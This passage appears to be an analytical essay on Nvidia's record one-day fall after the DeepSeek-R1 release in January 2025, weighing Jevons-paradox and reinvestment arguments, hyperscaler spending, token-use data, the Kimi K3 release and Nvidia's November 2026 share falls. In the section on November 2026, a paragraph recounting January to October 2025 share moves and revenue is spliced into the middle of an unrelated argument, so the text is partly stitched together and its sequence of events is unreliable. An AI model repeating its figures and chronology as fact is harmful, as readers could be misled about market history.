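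Some of the additional spending could also go to companies other than Nvidia. According to Nusca's newsletter, Nvidia had less of an edge in inference than in training, and AMD, Groq, Google and Amazon made competing chips. At *e* = 1.3, Nvidia could lose up to half its market share without losing revenue. At *e* = 1, any loss of share would reduce its revenue. In its *DeepSeek AI Coverage Summary*, Morningstar expected efficient models that did not rely on massive GPU clusters, but it also thought lower costs would make AI worthwhile for more purposes. It left its valuations of the affected companies unchanged.

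The first observations after R1's release pointed towards higher use. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek's models had already raised demand enough to affect H100 and H200 prices, though they also considered the Jevons argument overhyped. Nellis (2025) reported in *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips* that DeepSeek was struggling to serve all its new users on the day of the crash. We can infer little about *e* from either observation, because the app was free and famous that week, and a few days of higher chip prices could come from companies rushing to try R1.

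### Savings spent on stronger models

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave a different reason to expect continued demand for chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published two days after the crash, he argued that laboratories use the savings from more efficient training to train better models. If a new method halved the cost of reaching a given score on coding tasks, from $10 million to $5 million, a laboratory with $10 million would still spend all of it to get a higher score, because a more capable model is worth so much more. Its spending would be limited only by how much money it could raise.

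This argument holds even if users do not respond to lower prices straight away, but only if investors keep financing larger training runs and each improvement remains worth paying for. Rasgon similarly calculated that if DeepSeek had cut costs tenfold, the saving would offset one year's growth, because the cost of training leading models was rising about tenfold every year. He thought tenfold growth could not last, so he welcomed the efficiency gains.

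Amodei also argued that DeepSeek's saving was in line with the usual fall in training costs. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year, and he thought V3 was about a factor of two behind American models from the previous year. An eightfold saving would therefore be "on trend". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If the figure was $30 million, it cost about five times as much as V3.

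The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed trend and on the model chosen for comparison. In 2020, Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms reduced costs by a factor of 1.68 a year, not counting better hardware. He believed progress had sped up since, but at the old rate the expected saving would be only about 3.4-fold. V3 looks more unusual when compared with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released only five months earlier. According to Bernstein, V3 needed about 9% of the computation for pre-training, an 11-fold saving, while Amodei's fourfold trend would predict less than a twofold saving over five months. Part of the difference arises because Llama uses every parameter for every token; Bernstein found that mixture-of-experts designs like V3's typically save three- to sevenfold. Amodei's comparison with Sonnet is hard to check because Anthropic did not give an exact cost for that model.

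In a footnote, Amodei called Nvidia's fall "baffling" because he thought the release was clearly not bad for the company. He wrote that calculations of how many chips future AI would need had always allowed for falling costs. Laboratories like his may have planned this way, but he gave no evidence that Nvidia's investors had. In a February interview with ChinaTalk, he said that many people reacting to DeepSeek had not followed the earlier cost reductions. The fall is less baffling if some of them were investors who were only then learning of the trend.

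Amodei had two interests in the matter. His company, Anthropic, competed with DeepSeek, and Thompson had just called Anthropic probably the biggest loser of the weekend. The essay's main purpose was also to defend US controls on chip exports to China, which is easier if DeepSeek's success was an expected result from a company with plenty of chips. These interests do not make his account of reinvestment wrong. Costs had been falling for years while laboratories spent more on training, although this does not show how long the spending would continue.

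### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia praised DeepSeek on the day of the crash. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Nvidia calls DeepSeek an 'excellent AI advancement'*, the company described R1 as "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", which means improving answers by using more computation while a model is running. Nvidia added that inference "requires significant numbers of NVIDIA GPUs and high-performance networking". Test-time scaling joined pre-training and post-training as a third way to improve AI by using more chips.

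The technical point is correct, because R1's answers are so long that even cheap tokens can add up to a large computing bill. But the statement gave no estimate of how much the extra inference would offset savings elsewhere, and it did not mention that customers might buy inference chips from other suppliers.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, first spoke publicly about the sell-off in a recorded interview for DDN, an Nvidia business partner. *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff* (Nolan, 2025) reported his remarks on 21 February. Huang said the market had reacted as if "AI is finished". In his view, investors wrongly pictured AI as a large pre-training run followed by inference, and overlooked post-training, which would need a huge amount of computation to teach models to reason.

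Huang had lost nearly 20% of his wealth in the rout, and his description of the sellers was unfair to the more careful ones. Jefferies had worried about the growth of spending on data centres, and few of the investors who bought Meta and Apple that Monday can have thought AI was finished. Huang's point about post-training was also a forecast. R1's post-training had used a small fraction of the computation that went into V3. Amodei likewise expected laboratories' spending on post-training to rise quickly to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars, but in January 2025 every company was still spending little on it.

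## Share price and chip demand after the crash, 28 January 2025 to December 2026

On Tuesday 28 January 2025, the day after the crash, Nvidia's shares regained 44% of their loss and closed at $128.99. They fell 4.1% on Wednesday after reports that US officials were considering limits on sales of the H20 chip to China. By Monday 3 February the shares were slightly below their closing price on the day of the crash.

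| Date | Closing price | Compared with 24 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2025 | $142.62 | |
| 27 January 2025 | $118.42 | −17.0% |
| 28 January 2025 | $128.99 | −9.6% |
| 3 February 2025 | $116.66 | −18.2% |
| 20 February 2025 | $140.11 | −1.8% |
| 4 April 2025 | $94.31 | −33.9% |
| 9 June 2025 | $142.63 | one cent higher |
| 6 October 2026 | $239.24 | +67.7% |
| 20 November 2026 | $125.53 | −12.0% |

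Tariffs, as well as DeepSeek, contributed to Nvidia's low price on 3 February. President Trump had ordered tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China over the weekend, and the whole market fell that Monday. Within three weeks Nvidia had recovered to $140.11, nine-tenths of the way back to its price before the crash. If DeepSeek had permanently lowered investors' expectations of chip demand, other good news must have offset most of the effect by then.

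Nvidia's spring low had more to do with tariffs than with DeepSeek. Its shares slid through late February and March, then lost 14.6% in the two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world on 2 April. The S&P 500 lost 10.5% over the same two days, compared with 1.5% on the day of the DeepSeek crash. Doubts about data centres may have contributed to the earlier slide, since TD Cowen analysts reported in February that Microsoft had cancelled some leases.

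The effect of export rules is harder to separate from that of DeepSeek. On 15 April Nvidia disclosed that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China and expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, and its shares fell 6.9% the next day. DeepSeek's success with chips made for the Chinese market had strengthened the case for tighter controls, so it may have reduced Nvidia's sales in this way too. But the US government prevented these sales, so their loss does not show whether AI developers needed fewer chips.

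Nvidia first closed above its pre-crash price on 9 June 2025, nineteen weeks after the crash.

### What the largest buyers planned to spend

Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon all reported results within two weeks of the crash, and none cut its capital expenditure. On 29 January Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors it was too early to know what DeepSeek meant for spending on infrastructure, but he kept the plan he had announced the previous Friday.

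| Company | Plan in early 2025 | Plan in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about $80 billion, year to June 2025 | no annual figure; spent $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025 |
| Meta | $60–65 billion for 2025 | $115–135 billion for 2026 |
| Alphabet | about $75 billion for 2025 | $175–185 billion for 2026 |
| Amazon | about $100 billion for 2025 | about $200 billion for 2026 |

The plans from Alphabet and Amazon are better evidence of chip demand in early 2025, because Microsoft and Meta had set theirs before the crash. Alphabet announced its $75 billion plan on 4 February, after spending $52.5 billion in 2024, and Amazon announced its own two days later. However, large building projects take years, and a company that changed its mind about chips in the last week of January could hardly have revised its budget by the first week of February.

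By early 2026, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon had had a year to change course, and together they planned to spend about twice as much as they had planned for 2025. Jefferies had suggested that efficiency might instead reduce AI capital expenditure in 2026. Not all of the money went to Nvidia, since capital expenditure also pays for land, buildings and power equipment (and, at Amazon, warehouses), and both Alphabet and Amazon design some of their own AI chips.

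### Nvidia's sales and the use of AI

Nvidia's revenue is a more direct measure of chip demand. Taboga reports that it rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low* (2026), the company reported $115.8 billion in November 2026 for its latest quarter, more than twice the figure for a year earlier. The GPU downturn that Lombard Odier had expected into 2026 did not happen.

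People also used far more AI. Taboga estimates weekly use from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes programmers' requests on to many different models.

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, trillion tokens | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

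Total use on OpenRouter grew 109-fold in eighteen months. The four American laboratories lost most of their market share in the last six months, but use of their closed models still grew 39-fold over the whole period. Cheap and open-weight models therefore did not shrink the market for expensive ones, at least on that platform.

OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI traffic. Its customers can switch models easily, so cheap models probably gain share there faster than elsewhere. Some of its growth must also come from programmers who used to buy directly from an AI lab. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of chip demand, because a small model needs much less computation per token than a large one.

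Taboga calls the combination of cheaper tokens, greater use and higher chip sales "Jevons paradox in practice". The figures fit that reading, but they would also fit if demand had grown mostly for reasons other than price.

If the price of a task falls to a tenth and use rises 20-fold, total spending doubles. If the lower price caused all of the growth in use, the price elasticity of demand is 1.3 and the Jevons paradox holds. If the elasticity is only 0.5, the lower price increased use 3.2-fold, and something else, such as more capable models, multiplied it by another 6.3. If the elasticity is zero, other factors caused all of the growth. Spending doubles in all three cases, so a chip company's accounts would look the same.

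There is some evidence that other causes were large. Taboga notes that reasoning models and agents (systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks) raised the number of tokens needed per task. Price lists are further evidence. In January 2025 OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1. In July 2026 it charged $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5. If halving the price had caused the whole 39-fold rise in the use of closed models, the elasticity would have to be above 5, which is hard to believe.

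A defender of Jevons could answer that customers pay for finished work, and that the price of a given piece of work fell much further than the price lists suggest because a token from a 2026 model can do things that no token from o1 could. This is a fair reply, but it barely distinguishes cheaper models from better ones. DeepSeek's contribution was a lower cost for roughly the same capability, so measuring its effect would require data on how use changed when only the cost fell.

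Many customers were not very sensitive to price in the first months after R1. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025, in which closed models handled about 80% of tokens. The closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models that reached about 90% of their performance. Customers paid more for reliability, for the last 10% of performance, or to avoid the trouble of switching. Some companies did switch when the savings were large enough. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

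Nvidia's growth therefore rules out the sellers' simplest argument, that total demand for its chips would fall. Demand might still have grown faster if training and inference had stayed expensive, but that claim is weaker than the one that alarmed investors and much harder to test.

### A second Chinese release: Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which, like R1, came close to the best American models. It ranked third on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Moonshot said it would publish the model's weights. The stock market fell again. Taboga compares the two episodes, measuring the change for K3 from the close on 15 July to the close on 17 July.

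| Share or index | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor shares worldwide | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not listed | −35.1% |

The broad American indices fell by almost the same amounts, but different stocks fell. Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese laboratories that sell their own models, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 arrived. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but earn most of their money from other businesses, lost only 0.7% and 1.3%.

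Taboga's explanation is that K3 came with no claim of unusually low cost. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, about half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also used about twice as many tokens as the typical model to complete Artificial Analysis's tests, so running the tests cost only 29% less with K3 than with GPT-5.6 Sol. R1's prices had been one twenty-seventh of o1's. In July 2026, investors learned of another strong supplier of models, which was bad news for its competitors but gave investors little reason to expect lower chip sales.

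Comparing the two releases gives useful evidence about why Nvidia fell in January 2025. R1 and K3 both showed that a Chinese laboratory could approach the frontier, but only R1 suggested that this could be done cheaply, and Nvidia fell much further after R1. The same adjustment for the general market leaves about 14 percentage points of Nvidia's fall unexplained in January 2025 and less than 2 in July 2026. Meta's share price is also consistent with this, since K3 offered chip buyers such as Meta no saving.

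Two events are still a very small sample, and Taboga's warnings about the January figures apply to July too. There was more competing news in July, when investors were reassessing semiconductor shares in general and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again.

By July 2026 investors had also seen Nvidia's revenue almost double in the year after an earlier Chinese release had supposedly threatened it, so they might have reacted more calmly even to a model as cheap as R1. They soon had another reason for calm, when Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand for K3.

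### The falls of November 2026

Nvidia's next collapse followed a record close of $239.24 on 6 October 2026. The shares fell 9.2% on 5 November, and Scripps News' *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) blamed that day's losses on a rout in companies involved in building AI data centres. By 11 November the shares had fallen further in five days than in the DeepSeek crash, according to Ehsan's *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (2026). Ehsan attributed the fall to the board's investigation of Jensen Huang, a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China, and a high inflation figure.

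Nvidia's shares rose 8.9% on 28 January 2025, to $128.99, recovering part of the previous day's 17% fall. On 26 February the company reported quarterly revenue of $39.3 billion, up 78% from a year earlier, as demand for its AI chips continued to grow. Its market value passed $4 trillion in July and $5 trillion in October.

Cheap training was not among the main explanations for these falls. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026) pointed mainly to Huang's resignation and the board's investigation, and noted that investors had already been questioning whether demand for AI would last. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, added tighter credit, scrutiny of chip exports, and midterm elections in which voters had backed moratoriums on data centres. Investors had doubts about AI spending in both crashes,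 but in January 2025 they feared that AI companies would need fewer chips, whereas in November 2026 they feared that those companies would not earn enough to pay for all the chips they were buying.

Nvidia's share price of $125.53 was 12% lower than on the Friday before the DeepSeek crash, although its quarterly revenue had more than tripled from $35.1 billion, the last figure reported before the crash. Its market value had fallen from about 25 times annualised revenue to 6.5 times. Emanuel had warned in January 2025 that the share price left little room for disappointment, though he was not anticipating a scandal or an accounting inquiry.

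Then, on Monday 23 November, the board reinstated Huang. The shares rose 31%, their best day since 2003 (Phillips, *Nvidia Just Had Its Best Day Since 2003 on Jensen Huang's Return*, 2026). *Nvidia Stocks Surge over 30%, Gains Record $952bn* (THISDAYLIVE, 2026) reported a record gain in market value of $952 billion. Nothing about the demand for chips had changed over the weekend. A share price that can move this far on one appointment is a poor measure of future demand for GPUs, which is also a reason for caution about the January 2025 crash.

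### Whether the record still stands

The fall of 20 November was smaller in dollars than that of 27 January 2025. MarketWatch put Nvidia's market value at $3.03 trillion at the close, which implies about 24.14 billion shares. The loss per share was $20.45:

$20.45 × 24.14 billion = $494 billion

This is about $100 billion less than the $593 billion lost in the January 2025 crash. The 9.2% fall on 5 November cannot have broken that record either, because it would have erased only about $530 billion even if the shares had started the day at their all-time high. Nvidia did set a record for a single week, losing about $901 billion from 16 to 20 November, according to *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008* (Phillips, 2026).

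After the jump of 23 November the shares stood at about $165, so a new record one-day loss would have required a fall of about 15%. The falls reported since then have been smaller. ABC News' *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%* (2026) reported that Nvidia was down more than 7% in early trading on 25 November, and the shares lost just over 3% on 2 December.

On Friday 4 December, Nvidia's stock was down 8.1% with an hour of trading left, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Even from $165 a share, that drop would erase about $320 billion in market value. The shares fell after the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably delay its quarterly filing with the SEC, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). The likely delay and the accounting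 inquiry make the $115.8 billion revenue figure less certain than the earlier ones.

Nvidia's $593 billion loss in the DeepSeek crash was still the largest one-day fall in a company's market value in early December 2026, because few other companies are large enough to lose that much in a day. Alphabet, worth $3.24 trillion on 20 November, would have to fall 18% to match it.
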